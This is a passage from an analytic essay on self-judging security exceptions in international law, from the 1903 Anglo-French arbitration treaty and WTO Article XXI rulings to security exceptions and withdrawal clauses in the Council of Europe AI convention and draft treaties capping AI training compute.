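This goes too far as a general rule, since most treaties bind states without giving any court the power to interpret them. Lauterpacht anticipated the objection and answered that under an ordinary treaty neither party can impose its own reading on the other. His answer is good where the parties have agreed that one government's opinion is final, but weaker for the 1903 treaty, in which neither government had expressly promised to accept the other's opinion.

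The Oxford jurist James Brierly, by contrast, thought states had to trust the international legal system before they would submit their most important disputes to it. He and Lauterpacht could both be right, since a dispute may be suitable for judges even if no government will submit it to them. But their views support different policies. If trust has to come first, a court that strikes down self-judging clauses may drive governments away. Lauterpacht feared that a court that tolerated them would let governments enjoy the prestige of accepting its jurisdiction while keeping their freedom to refuse it.

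He found some encouragement in the record between the wars. He reported that treaties letting a party decide whether a tribunal had jurisdiction almost disappeared once the Permanent Court existed. Of more than two hundred treaties in a United Nations survey covering 1928 to 1948, he found perhaps six that reserved this right. Governments had moved a long way from the 1903 formula within a generation. But in 1946 the United States revived the practice, and other states copied it.

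### The Norwegian loans

Article 36 of the International Court's Statute allows a state to file a declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction in advance over legal disputes with any other state that has accepted the same obligation. The American declaration of 1946 excluded domestic matters and let the United States decide which matters were domestic. This exception became known as the Connally Amendment. The United States regarded it as a veto over the Court's jurisdiction, according to Schill and Briese's *If the State Considers* (2009).

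France adopted similar wording in 1949, excluding disputes about matters essentially within its national jurisdiction "as understood by the Government of the French Republic". Norway's 1946 declaration contained no such exception but was conditional on reciprocity.

France and Norway had been arguing since 1925 about bonds that Norway and two Norwegian banks had issued on the French market between 1885 and 1909. France maintained that the bonds promised repayment in gold value. Norway suspended the conversion of its banknotes into gold in 1914 and, after some reversals, again in 1931. A Norwegian law of 1923 let debtors postpone payment when a creditor refused to take notes at their nominal gold value. France proposed a commission of experts, arbitration, or a reference to the Court. Norway declined each time and said the bondholders should sue in Norwegian courts, which they never did.

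France brought the case in July 1955, relying on the two declarations. The judgment of the International Court of Justice (1957) turned the French exception against France, in these steps:

1. The Court had jurisdiction only over disputes that both states had agreed to submit.
2. France had accepted less than Norway, so the French limits applied to both.
3. Norway could therefore exclude any dispute that Norway understood to be essentially within its own national jurisdiction.
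4. Norway had said that the loans were such a matter, so the Court could not hear the case.

The judges voted twelve to three for this result. Basdevant, in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Basdevant (translation)*, objected less to the reservation than to how his colleagues had interpreted Norway's use of it.

Under reciprocity, a government that sued could have its own self-judging reservation invoked against it. This happened to the United States when it brought a case against Bulgaria over an airliner shot down in 1955, and Bulgaria invoked the Connally Amendment, the American self-judging reservation. Schill and Briese recount that the American government argued at one point that the reservation did not permit an arbitrary decision in bad faith, and later tried to withdraw the argument. They found that by 2009 only five declarations contained such reservations, those of Liberia, Malawi,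 Mexico, the Philippines and Sudan.

The vital interests clause had the same drawback from the start, because both parties to a bilateral treaty could use it. Under the 1903 treaty between Britain and France, Britain could not reserve the right to refuse arbitration on grounds of national honor without giving France the same right.

France also cited two older texts in the Norwegian case, the 1907 convention on contract debts that General Porter had proposed at The Hague and a Franco-Norwegian arbitration convention of 1904. The International Court of Justice answered that the 1907 convention only prevented a state from using force before it had tried arbitration and did not make arbitration compulsory. The Court would not consider the 1904 convention as a basis for jurisdiction because France had not relied on it when it brought the case.

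They also avoided the question that interested lawyers most, whether a state could validly make such a reservation. Neither party had challenged the reservation's validity. France had little reason to attack its own declaration, and Norway was using the reservation as a defense.

### Lauterpacht's separate opinion

Lauterpacht agreed that the Court had no jurisdiction, but he thought the majority should have decided whether the French declaration was valid. In his view it was void, so France had no basis on which to sue.

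His first ground was that the Court's Statute has the judges settle any dispute about their own jurisdiction. A government could accept as little jurisdiction as it liked, but it could not reserve the power to decide whether a case fell within the part it had accepted. He recognized that this objection does not apply to the treaties before 1914, because disputes under them did not go to a court with a similar statute.

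Lauterpacht's second ground was his old argument that a self-judged duty is not a legal duty. France had apparently excluded only domestic matters, which might have left a real obligation in all other cases. Lauterpacht replied that almost everything a state does happens on its own territory or under its own laws, so it can plausibly call nearly any dispute domestic. To find bad faith, a judge would first have to examine the merits, which the reservation was meant to prevent.

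This reply depends on how broad the exception is. "Vital interests" is nearly as elastic as "domestic", and "honor" may be more so. But a government would have found it much harder to argue in good faith that a small customs claim threatened its "independence", at least in the narrow sense of the word that Root preferred.

Lauterpacht considered deleting only the words that made France the judge of which matters were domestic. France would then have had a valid declaration with an ordinary exception for domestic matters, and Norway would have lost its defense. He rejected this because governments had considered those words so important that France would not have accepted jurisdiction without them. Deleting them would also have rewarded France, which had written the invalid clause.

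He was impatient with arguments like Fry's that such a promise has moral weight. Anyone who stresses the moral value of a declaration, he wrote, goes some way toward admitting that it has no legal force. He also doubted that governments were reluctant to invoke exceptions, because a state brought before the Court rarely admits that the Court has jurisdiction.

His own account of the case is less one-sided. Norway raised the French reservation only as a fallback and then kept it in the background. He attributed this to a government's dislike of relying on an objection that succeeds by "the bare assertion" of its own will. Fry would have recognized the embarrassment, but it did not make Norway withdraw the objection, which won the case.

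Lauterpacht called the treaties signed before the First World War "devoid of an element of effective legal obligation" and said they had only provided a basis for a special agreement if both parties wanted one. He added that nobody had ever applied them against the will of a defendant state.

That last point is weaker than it seems, because an unwilling party could also withhold the special agreement under a treaty with no exceptions, such as the one between Denmark and the Netherlands. Lauterpacht was right that the treaties gave a claimant no way to compel the other party, but he was wrong to treat this as proof that the parties had no duty.

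### Escaping the court or escaping the duty

Schill and Briese sort self-judging clauses into four types, according to what the state escapes by invoking them.

| Type of clause | What the state escapes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exception to a treaty duty | A particular duty, while the rest of the treaty still binds it | The security exception in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade |
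| Withdrawal clause | The whole treaty | Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons |
| Limit on jurisdiction | The duty to go before a court or arbitrators | The vital interests clause; the French declaration of 1949 |
| Reservation on joining a treaty | A duty it never fully accepts | The American reservation to the Genocide Convention, which protects the US Constitution "as interpreted by the United States" |

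The vital interests clause belongs to the third type. Schill and Briese quote Michael Hahn, who counted more than a hundred treaty clauses modeled on the 1903 clause. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) belongs to the first type, and the difference matters a good deal to the other party.

Suppose that in 1908 Britain had doubled its duty on French wine in breach of a commercial treaty, and had pleaded a vital interest when France asked for arbitration. France could not have taken the dispute to a tribunal, but the duty would still have been unlawful. France could have kept demanding its removal and described any retaliation as a response to a breach. Today, if Article XXI of the GATT covers a tariff increase, the increase breaks none of the agreement's rules, and the exporting country has no claim under them.

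A self-judging exception of the GATT kind can therefore deprive the other party of more than the 1903 clause did, though it leaves the judges more authority. Pleading a vital interest under a treaty like that of 1903 prevents the case from starting, while pleading Article XXI raises a defense that someone must rule on unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

Governments can agree otherwise. The 2006 trade agreement between the United States and Peru has a security exception for measures that a party "considers necessary". A footnote adds that if a party invokes the exception in an arbitration, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies". India and Singapore likewise agreed that arbitrators could not review security decisions in investment disputes. Schill and Briese conclude that without such explicit wording, a self-judging clause leaves the tribunal's jurisdiction in place and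 only limits how closely it may examine the state's decision.

### "Necessary" and "considers necessary"

In the 1980s Nicaragua sued the United States over its support for armed rebels, its mining of Nicaraguan ports and a trade embargo. One of Nicaragua's claims rested on a 1956 commercial treaty, which allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court's jurisdiction while the case was pending.

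In its 1986 judgment, the Court itself decided whether the American measures were necessary, and held that they were not. It contrasted the 1956 commercial treaty with the GATT, which lets a state take action that "it considers necessary". The treaty omitted those words, so it did not leave the decision to either government. Schill and Briese read the passage as a hint that the Court might have declined to review a clause with the GATT wording.

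Arbitrators followed the same rule when American investors brought claims over Argentina's measures during its 2001–2002 economic crisis. Argentina relied on an exception for "necessary" measures and said that it was the judge of necessity. Several tribunals rejected this because the exception did not expressly say so. The tribunal in *LG&E v. Argentina* added that it would have reviewed Argentina's good faith even under a self-judging clause, and that the result would not have differed much from its full review. If that were generally true, the words "it considers" would have almost no effect.

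Under this approach, a modern court might not treat the 1903 treaty as self-judging, since it has no such words. But Schill and Briese accept that a clause can be implicitly self-judging if the parties' intention is otherwise clear, and Lauterpacht wrote that states generally understood the old treaties that way.

The International Court first had to apply an expressly self-judging treaty clause in 2008, in a case between Djibouti and France. Bernard Borrel, a French judge working for Djibouti's justice ministry, had died there in 1995. Djibouti's authorities accepted suicide as the explanation, but a French investigation continued. Djibouti later reopened its own inquiry and asked for the French file under a treaty on mutual assistance in criminal matters.

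A French investigating judge refused Djibouti's request for a case file. Article 2 of the treaty let a state withhold assistance if it "considers" that the request is likely to harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. The judge explained that the file contained declassified defense documents. She also suspected that Djibouti wanted the file for use in a related French case against two Djiboutian officials.

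France argued that it alone could decide whether its essential interests were at stake. The Court accepted that the treaty gave France wide discretion, but held that France had to use it in good faith. It found that France's reason, which concerned defense documents, fell within Article 2 and that France had acted in good faith. France lost on a separate point because the treaty required it to tell Djibouti its reasons, and it had not properly done so.

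This good-faith review was light. The Court did not ask how much harm the documents could do or whether France could have sent the rest of the file. Judge Keith thought the Court should have done so. He would have asked whether the French judge had used her power for its proper purpose and ignored irrelevant considerations. In his view she had not met this standard, partly because she never considered sending part of the file, although the defense ministry had not objected to that. Schill and Briese see another weakness in the majority's test, which a government can pass by giving one respectable reason even if its real motive was different.

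Even so, the Court had done something that Lauterpacht thought impossible in *Norwegian Loans*. It could do so partly because, unlike in that case, the self-judging clause concerned only France's duty to hand over evidence. France had agreed to let the Court hear Djibouti's complaint, so the judges did not have to claim a power that France had denied them.

Their approach gives Wilson's remaining duty some legal force. If a tribunal with jurisdiction had reviewed a plea of honor in 1908, even this light test would have required the government to give a reason connected to honor, though a minister could usually have supplied one.

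### Article XXI before 2019

Article XXI of the GATT allows a state to take action that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, provided the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to the arms trade or military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The drafters attached the words "it considers" to the necessity requirement. For seventy years, the main legal question was whether they also meant each state to judge whether its action met one of the other three conditions.

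For decades, governments argued about the security exception in Article XXI of the GATT without getting a ruling. When Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls in 1949, the British delegate said that every country must be the judge of its own security in the last resort. Ghana relied on the same view in 1961 to justify a boycott of Portuguese goods, arguing that Portugal's presence in Angola threatened peace in Africa. During the Falklands war of 1982, the European Community stopped imports from Argentina and said it owed nobody a justification. Brazil replied that the Community still had to show it met the article's conditions.

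The member governments adopted a decision later that year that fell between these positions. It provided that states using Article XXI should inform the others as fully as possible, and that the states affected would keep all their rights under the agreement. Schill and Briese take this to mean that the ordinary dispute procedure still applied.

Under the original GATT, governments set up panels of experts by consensus, so the government complained of could insist on terms that limited what the panel decided, as a defendant could with the special agreement before 1914. When Nicaragua challenged the American embargo in 1985, the United States agreed to a panel only if it did not examine the American use of Article XXI. The panel could not rule on that use, but it asked how the members could prevent excessive use of the exception if each state alone interpreted it.

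The World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over the GATT in 1995, reversed the rule. A panel now goes ahead, and its report becomes binding, unless every member agrees to stop it. The governments made no exception for Article XXI. Two early disputes that might have tested the article ended outside the panel system, one over American sanctions aimed at Cuba and one over a tariff Nicaragua imposed on goods from Honduras and Colombia.

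By 2009 most scholars accepted that a WTO panel could review a plea under Article XXI for good faith, but Schill and Briese found them divided on the test. Hahn would have required that the state honestly believe in the threat and have no protectionist purpose. Another writer suggested asking whether the state had treated similar threats from different countries alike. Some wanted the panel to judge whether the measure was proportionate, while others thought this would take away the discretion the clause granted.

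Schill and Briese preferred an analogy with administrative law, under which judges review decisions that a statute leaves to an official. The judges can check the official's purpose and procedure without remaking the decision. The analogy is useful because it shows that discretion can be wide and still limited by law. It is weaker on establishing facts, because national judges can usually order officials to produce their files, while a WTO panel cannot compel a government that pleads secrecy to do so.

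### Russia's transit restrictions

In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) a WTO panel ruled on Article XXI for the first time. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory by road and rail to Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and other countries. Ukraine complained that this broke the GATT's rules on freedom of transit. Russia answered that it had acted in an emergency in international relations and that the panel had no jurisdiction to examine the matter further. The United States, a third party in the case, supported that reading.

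The panel held that it did have jurisdiction, and divided the decision between itself and Russia:

1. The panel decided for itself whether an emergency existed and whether Russia had acted during it. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political or economic disagreements did not qualify.
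2. Russia could define its own essential security interests, but it had to do so in good faith. It could not relabel a trade interest as a security interest, and it had to describe the interest clearly enough for the panel to see that it was genuine.
3. The panel asked whether the measures were so remote from the emergency that nobody could plausibly regard them as protecting that interest.
4. If the measures passed that test, Russia alone decided whether they were necessary.

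Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had been in an emergency since 2014 and the restrictions were plausibly connected with the emergency. Russia had said very little about the interests it was protecting, but the panel required less explanation the closer an emergency came to war. Neither side appealed, and the WTO's members adopted the report.

The first step limited self-judging the most, and the 1903 formula has no equivalent. Lansdowne and Cambon listed no outward circumstances, such as a war or a trade in arms, that arbitrators could have checked before considering a government's opinion of its interests. A tribunal applying the 2019 test to a plea of honor could have used only the second and third steps. Bad drafting of the first layer would have mattered less if the second had existed.

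A government can still lose under the plausibility test. In 2020 another panel applied the 2019 approach to a similar exception in the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. Qatar had complained about Saudi Arabia's treatment of a Qatari broadcaster after the two states broke off relations. The panel accepted that Saudi Arabia could keep the company from hiring Saudi lawyers, because Saudi Arabia wanted to end all dealings with Qatar. It saw no connection between that aim and the Saudi failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster, a failure that also harmed companies from other countries.

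### The American tariffs on steel and aluminum

In March 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminum, citing national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each brought a case. The American government argued that Article XXI left the matter to its own judgment. It also said that global excess capacity in steel and aluminum was weakening industries its defense depended on.

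The panels reported in December 2022 and rejected the defense in all four cases. They held that an emergency in international relations must be grave enough to seriously affect how states deal with each other, and that excess capacity had not caused one. They therefore did not need to decide whether the United States sincerely believed it needed the tariffs.

This is stricter than good-faith review. Under the Djibouti test, the American government could probably have succeeded by presenting the decline of its steel industry as an honest security concern. A panel that decides for itself whether there is an emergency can reject the defense without calling the government dishonest. Marschall had warned in 1907 that disputes over the exceptions could be harder to settle than the original ones, and a test based on objective facts avoids some of that difficulty.

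The United States rejected the reports at once. The US Trade Representative's office said that the government would not let WTO panels decide matters of its essential security and did not intend to remove the tariffs because of the rulings. In January 2023 the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments to it. WTO rules bar members from adopting a report while an appeal is pending, so the four rulings did not become binding.

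The United States lost the argument that Article XXI was self-judging but still kept its tariffs. It could keep the rulings against it from becoming final, whereas the two Central American court judgments that Nicaragua rejected were already final.

The United States kept to this position in 2025. In March President Trump raised the aluminum tariff to 25 percent and ended some countries' exemptions from the steel and aluminum tariffs. In June he doubled both tariffs to 50 percent for most countries. When other governments asked for consultations at the WTO, the United States replied that the organization could not review or resolve questions of national security. In a paper on WTO reform circulated in December 2025, it repeated that each member judges its own essential security. The Appellate Body still had no members in 2026, and the appeals in the four steel and aluminum cases remained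 undecided.

Brierly's point about trust fits this episode better than Lauterpacht's point about logic. The panels had interpreted the exception with some care and left governments a wide choice of security measures. The United States objected to anyone else interpreting it. Other WTO members had less reason to share that objection after 2019, because the first government to plead Article XXI before a WTO panel had won.

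## Security exceptions in AI agreements

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) for signature in September 2024 that exempts national security and national defense. Most of the treaties that researchers have drafted to limit the most advanced AI contain no such exemption, but they let a state withdraw if it decides that its supreme interests are in danger.

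### The Framework Convention on AI

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (Council of Europe, 2024) requires parties to take measures to keep AI activities consistent with the three aims in its title. They must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each party chooses how to address the risks from other companies' AI activities and files a declaration explaining its choice.

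The Council's members, the European Union and eleven other states that took part in the negotiations may sign the convention. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. A signatory is not bound until it ratifies, and the convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

Article 3 treats security and defense separately. Under paragraph 2, a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to AI activities related to the protection of its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities will comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the party's democratic institutions. Paragraph 4 excludes matters of national defense from the convention altogether, without any such condition.

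The convention does not specify who decides whether an activity relates to national security. It also omits the words "it considers", on which governments have relied under Article XXI of the GATT. Without those words, a court could judge the matter for itself under the International Court of Justice's reasoning in Nicaragua's case against the United States, but the convention gives no court that task. Article 29 requires parties in dispute to seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means "of their choice", which can include help from the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of the parties' representatives. A government can therefore decline arbitration without invoking national security.

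The drafters interpret the security exception fairly narrowly in the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty. The exception applies "only if and insofar" as an activity relates to national security. If a system has both security and civilian uses, the convention still covers the civilian ones. It also covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. The report can help readers understand the convention, but it is not an authoritative interpretation.

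A government might buy face-recognition software that its police use to find thieves and its security service uses to follow foreign agents. The convention covers the police use but not the security service's. If the police scan the crowd at a demonstration, and the government says that foreign agents organized it, that use may fall outside the convention too. Another party could object, but no one could settle the dispute without both governments' consent.

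If a government withholds an activity from the convention on security grounds, the other parties might never hear of it. Each government must report within two years, and periodically after that, on how it applies the convention to public authorities and companies. Article 24 does not require it to list the activities it has withheld. The Conference decides the format of the reports and could ask for such a list, but a government could answer that the convention does not apply to those activities.

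Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security provision a "blanket exemption". That description fits the defense provision better, because the security exception is conditional. The article also quotes the exception as covering "national interests", but the convention's phrase is "national security interests". The misquoted wording would be much broader, and close to the vital interests exception of 1903. SecurityWeek objects that in tense times a state can call almost anything a matter of national security, the same complaint Barclay made about vital interests.

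The convention exempts any activity "related to" security, but the negotiators could have chosen tighter wording. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used "exclusively" for national security, according to a proposal for the Union to conclude the convention, reproduced by EU Monitor. The Act would probably still cover software that the police shared with the security service.

A party can leave the convention at any time without giving reasons, and its withdrawal takes effect three to four months later. It cannot add its own exceptions when it joins, because the convention allows only one reservation, which is for federal states.

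### Promises that are not legally binding

A promise that is not legally binding can also be qualified. For example, a group of governments and AI companies might declare that they would have outsiders test new models "where appropriate".

Although there would be no legal duty to escape, those two words would still weaken the moral pressure that Fry relied on in 1907. If a company promised testing without qualification and then released an untested model, anyone could see that it had broken its word. With the qualification, the company could reply that testing was not appropriate. Unlike a government under the 1903 formula, it would not have to claim that security or any other particular interest was at stake.

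### Draft treaties to limit advanced AI

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, wrote a short treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023). It would cap the computation used to develop an AI system at 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model. States would ban systems above the cap and regulate those above 10^21 FLOP. The ban covers "civilian or military" development and use, with no security exception. States in dispute would consult each other and settle the matter by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, much as under the Framework Convention.

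*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much more detailed treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a threat to human survival. The treaty would also ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require on-site American and Chinese inspectors to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility.

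The draft's articles on training, chips, inspections and disputes contain no security exception. Scher and colleagues expected armies and intelligence agencies to resist monitoring of their data centers, so the draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. The limits on training still apply at those sites, so a government could use its security interests only to change how others check its compliance.

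Under the draft agreement, a government accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the answer does not settle the matter, the complaining government can take it to an Executive Council, which can order extra monitoring, require the other side to give up hardware or call for sanctions. The Council would initially have two members, the United States and China, and its "proactive" decisions would need consensus. The draft does not make clear whether a finding of breach is a proactive decision. If it is, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself, but other parties could not. Under the Anglo-American treaty of 1911, each side could also block a finding, but only if enough of its commissioners, who were sworn to be impartial, agreed to block it.

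Scher and colleagues give governments wider freedom in another article. If there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence, any party may take "Protective Actions" against it, from cyber sabotage to military strikes. These must be necessary and proportionate, and the Council reviews them. But the government taking action judges the evidence first, and the Council's review may come after the damage is done. A self-judged security claim could therefore justify an attack, which is far more serious than a refusal to arbitrate.

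Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) concentrates on how such an agreement should end. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Any party could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events. Finke does not propose a security exception or a procedure for disputes.

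| Text | Security and defense | Disputes | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Security activities exempt on conditions; defense outside the treaty | Negotiation or other agreed means | Any time, no reasons, three to four months |
| Miotti | No exception; military AI expressly covered | Consultation, then negotiation or other agreed means | Supreme interests, with reasons, six months |
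| Scher and colleagues | Lighter checks at sensitive sites | Answer in five days, then the Executive Council | Supreme interests, twelve months, after giving up or disabling large chip clusters |
| Finke | None proposed | None proposed | Extraordinary events, four months; five-year term |

### Withdrawal for supreme interests

The wording of these withdrawal clauses comes from arms control treaties. Under Article XVII of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, which Finke quotes, the United States or the Soviet Union could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject had "jeopardized the supreme interests" of that country. Miotti's draft and the one by Scher and colleagues both let a state withdraw "if it decides" that this has happened. Supreme interests are no easier to define than vital interests, and each state again decides for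 itself whether they are at risk.

A state that withdraws gives up the treaty's benefits along with its duties, but a state that uses an exception can keep the benefits. Suppose two rivals have accepted a cap on training, and one wants to train a larger model for its army. If the treaty has a self-judging security exception, that state can train the model, still expect its rival to respect the cap for civilian models, and keep receiving the treaty's inspection reports. If the treaty has only a withdrawal clause, the state must announce that it is leaving and obey the cap until the notice period ends, which gives its rival time to object, make an offer or prepare to leave too.

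Lauterpacht's objection to duties that a state judges for itself applies less strongly to a right of withdrawal. A government that may leave on six months' notice is still bound until the notice expires, so training above the cap next week would be a breach whatever it thought of its interests. Under the 1903 formula, by contrast, a government could refuse arbitration by pleading a vital interest on the day it received the request.

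The notice period for withdrawal must be long enough to be useful to the other parties, but a longer one makes the treaty harder to accept. Finke chose four months by imagining a state outside the agreement that had acquired enough chips to catch up and had begun building a data center. The fastest anyone had built a large AI data center up to then was about four months, so members would have time to leave and stay ahead. Four months is shorter than most notice periods, falling at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 international agreements that Finke cites.

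Scher and colleagues worry more about the state that leaves. They require twelve months' notice, during which the state must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them unusable. After leaving, it is still subject to Protective Actions if it tries to build superintelligence. This protects the other parties well, but it makes withdrawal almost useless to a government that wants to leave to build advanced AI. Such a government might prefer to break the treaty and keep its chips.

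Withdrawals from arms treaties have been rare and disputed. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying that the treaty kept it from defending its people against missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states. North Korea gave notice under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, revoked it before it took effect, and withdrew in 2003. Its reasons included American hostility, but many governments still do not recognize the withdrawal. The treaties required states to explain why they were leaving, but governments still disagreed about whether the explanations were good enough.

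Even when a treaty has a withdrawal clause, a dissatisfied state might not use it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes how Russia stopped American inspections under New START, a successor to the 1991 treaty, in August 2022. Russia suspended its participation the following February, with President Putin citing Western support for Ukraine. It said it would still respect the limits on warheads, but the United States could no longer check whether it did. The treaty provided for withdrawal but not for suspension, so Russia, like Nicaragua in 1917, was in effect claiming a security exception that the parties had never agreed on.

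A state could still leave a treaty that had no withdrawal clause. Finke quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows withdrawal if the parties intended to permit it or if the nature of the treaty implies it. A fundamental change that nobody foresaw can also release a state under strict conditions, and Finke thinks a rapid advance by an outside power might qualify. Unlike the supreme-interests clause, these rules do not depend on the departing state's own opinion.

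### How far the comparison with 1903 holds

The Framework Convention is the closest to the Anglo-French treaty. Like Lansdowne and Cambon, its negotiators did not specify who decides whether an exception applies, and no tribunal can correct a party that applies the exceptions too broadly. In practice, each government decides for itself and need not explain why.

A government that pleaded a vital interest under the 1903 treaty avoided arbitration but was still bound by the duty in dispute. By contrast, a party to the Framework Convention that relies on the security exception has no duty under the convention for the activities the exception covers. Its other obligations remain, and for many governments they include the European Convention on Human Rights. Someone wrongly watched by a security service in one of those countries may still have a case before the human rights court in Strasbourg.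 The exception therefore harms individuals less than its wording suggests, but it removes any protection that only the AI convention offers.

Security also covers a larger share of the subject in a treaty capping the most powerful AI models than it did in the arbitration treaties. In 1908 few people would have thought that an unpaid debt or a quarrel over customs forms threatened a nation's survival, so even a broad exception left plenty to arbitrate. Much of what the Framework Convention regulates, such as the use of AI in hiring or welfare payments, is similarly remote from national security. But the same powerful model can serve businesses, spies and armies, and a government could honestly say that nearly every large training run affected its security. Scher and colleagues note that other drafters might prefer to treat AI data centers as military facilities. If the treaty also exempted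 military facilities, little of the cap would remain.

A single use of a security exception could also do more damage in an AI agreement than in an arbitration treaty. A state's refusal to arbitrate one dispute left the rest of an arbitration treaty intact. Scher and colleagues believe that one superintelligence built anywhere could be as dangerous as a nuclear war. If they are right, a single use of an exception could defeat the purpose of the agreement for everyone. This difference hardly matters for a treaty about discrimination or surveillance.

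The greatest difference is that a government can use a security exception in an AI treaty without other governments seeing it. To use an exception in the 1903 treaty, a government had to refuse a request for arbitration, so its partner knew about the refusal even if it thought the reasons dishonest. A party to an AI treaty can say nothing and run the system. Newspapers and parliaments then have no refusal to criticize, and Fry's moral pressure has no effect.

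Removing the exception would not solve this problem by itself. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the program. Inspection could make even a treaty with an exception more like the 1903 model. If large groups of chips had to be kept in declared buildings with inspectors present, a government claiming an exception would have to send the inspectors away, and everybody would know.

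### Drafting remedies

Drafters could allow no exceptions to some duties, as France and Denmark did in 1911. A numerical limit avoids much of the trouble the 1907 delegates had in classifying commercial disputes. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and argue that numbers prevent quarrels over vague words.

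A cap on computation in an AI agreement would have to be lowered repeatedly, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year, by one estimate. After two years, a developer could match an older model with about a ninth of the computation. A government that cannot invoke a security exception could instead resist each reduction in the cap.

A second remedy is to require notice, with reasons, whenever a state uses the exception. Scher and colleagues require a public statement for Protective Actions, in which the government must explain its purpose, identify its targets and state the conditions under which it will stop. A similar notice for a security exception could name the general purpose and the facilities involved without describing the system. If the treaty provided for good-faith review, judges could examine the notice. Governments would probably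 fall back on standard phrases, but even then the other parties would know that the exception was in use.

An outside body could also decide what the exception covers. Governments are most likely to accept this on questions of fact. Inspectors might determine whether a data center is training a model above the cap, and leave the government to judge its own security interests. Scher and colleagues would give a technical body some power of this kind, letting it permit larger training runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, though either the United States or China could veto its decisions.

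Time limits would suit some duties better than others. An exception for a surveillance system could lapse after ninety days unless the government renewed it, and the renewals would make a long emergency harder to hide. A time limit would do little for a cap on training, so approval in advance is much more useful there. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100 chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same efficiency, 10,000 of them would need little more than a day. A state could finish a forbidden model long before its exception lapsed, and even before its five days to answer a complaint were over.

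The other parties could also have a right to respond when a state invokes the exception. Reciprocity restrained governments a little under the old clauses. In an AI treaty, the obvious response to a rival's forbidden training run is to start another, which would bring back the race the treaty was meant to stop. Extra inspections or a halt to chip sales would be safer. Under the Framework Convention, responding in kind would make no sense, because a government would be protecting its own people less in order to punish another state.

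### Whether the major powers would join

The main objection to these remedies is that the most important states might refuse to sign. The United States has rejected WTO panel rulings on its security measures, and it would probably object more strongly to foreign judges reviewing its military AI. Finke argues that governments will prefer a treaty they can leave, because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. Governments are also more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little freedom.

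The nuclear treaties seem to support this objection. About 190 states belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while no state with nuclear weapons has signed the more demanding Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. But both treaties allow states to withdraw because of extraordinary events. Although the newer treaty requires longer notice and keeps a state bound while it is at war, the nuclear powers surely stay out mainly because they would have to disarm. Governments may care more about what they must do under a treaty than about how easily they can leave it.

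Drafters can also offer benefits in return for stricter terms. Wasil and colleagues note that the international agencies for nuclear energy and chemical weapons help their members with peaceful uses of nuclear technology and chemistry. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, only members could buy AI chips from other members. A government might accept stricter terms to keep that access, though it would matter less to a country that could make its own chips.

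Finke recommends a withdrawal clause mainly because some capable state might not join. If every such state joined, Finke would omit the clause, citing the disputed withdrawals from the nuclear and missile treaties and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. But after a minimum period, any party to the Washington treaty could end it on two years' notice without giving reasons, so it is better evidence for a fixed initial term than for a treaty with no exit.

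For a cap on advanced AI, a withdrawal clause with long notice seems a better concession to the major powers than a security exception. It gives a government the lawful way out that Barclay valued, but the government cannot leave in secret or keep its rivals bound after it leaves. An exception does less harm in the Framework Convention, because the convention's rules on welfare offices and employers are worth having even if intelligence agencies stay outside. Its members would lose little by requiring any government that uses the exception to tell the others.
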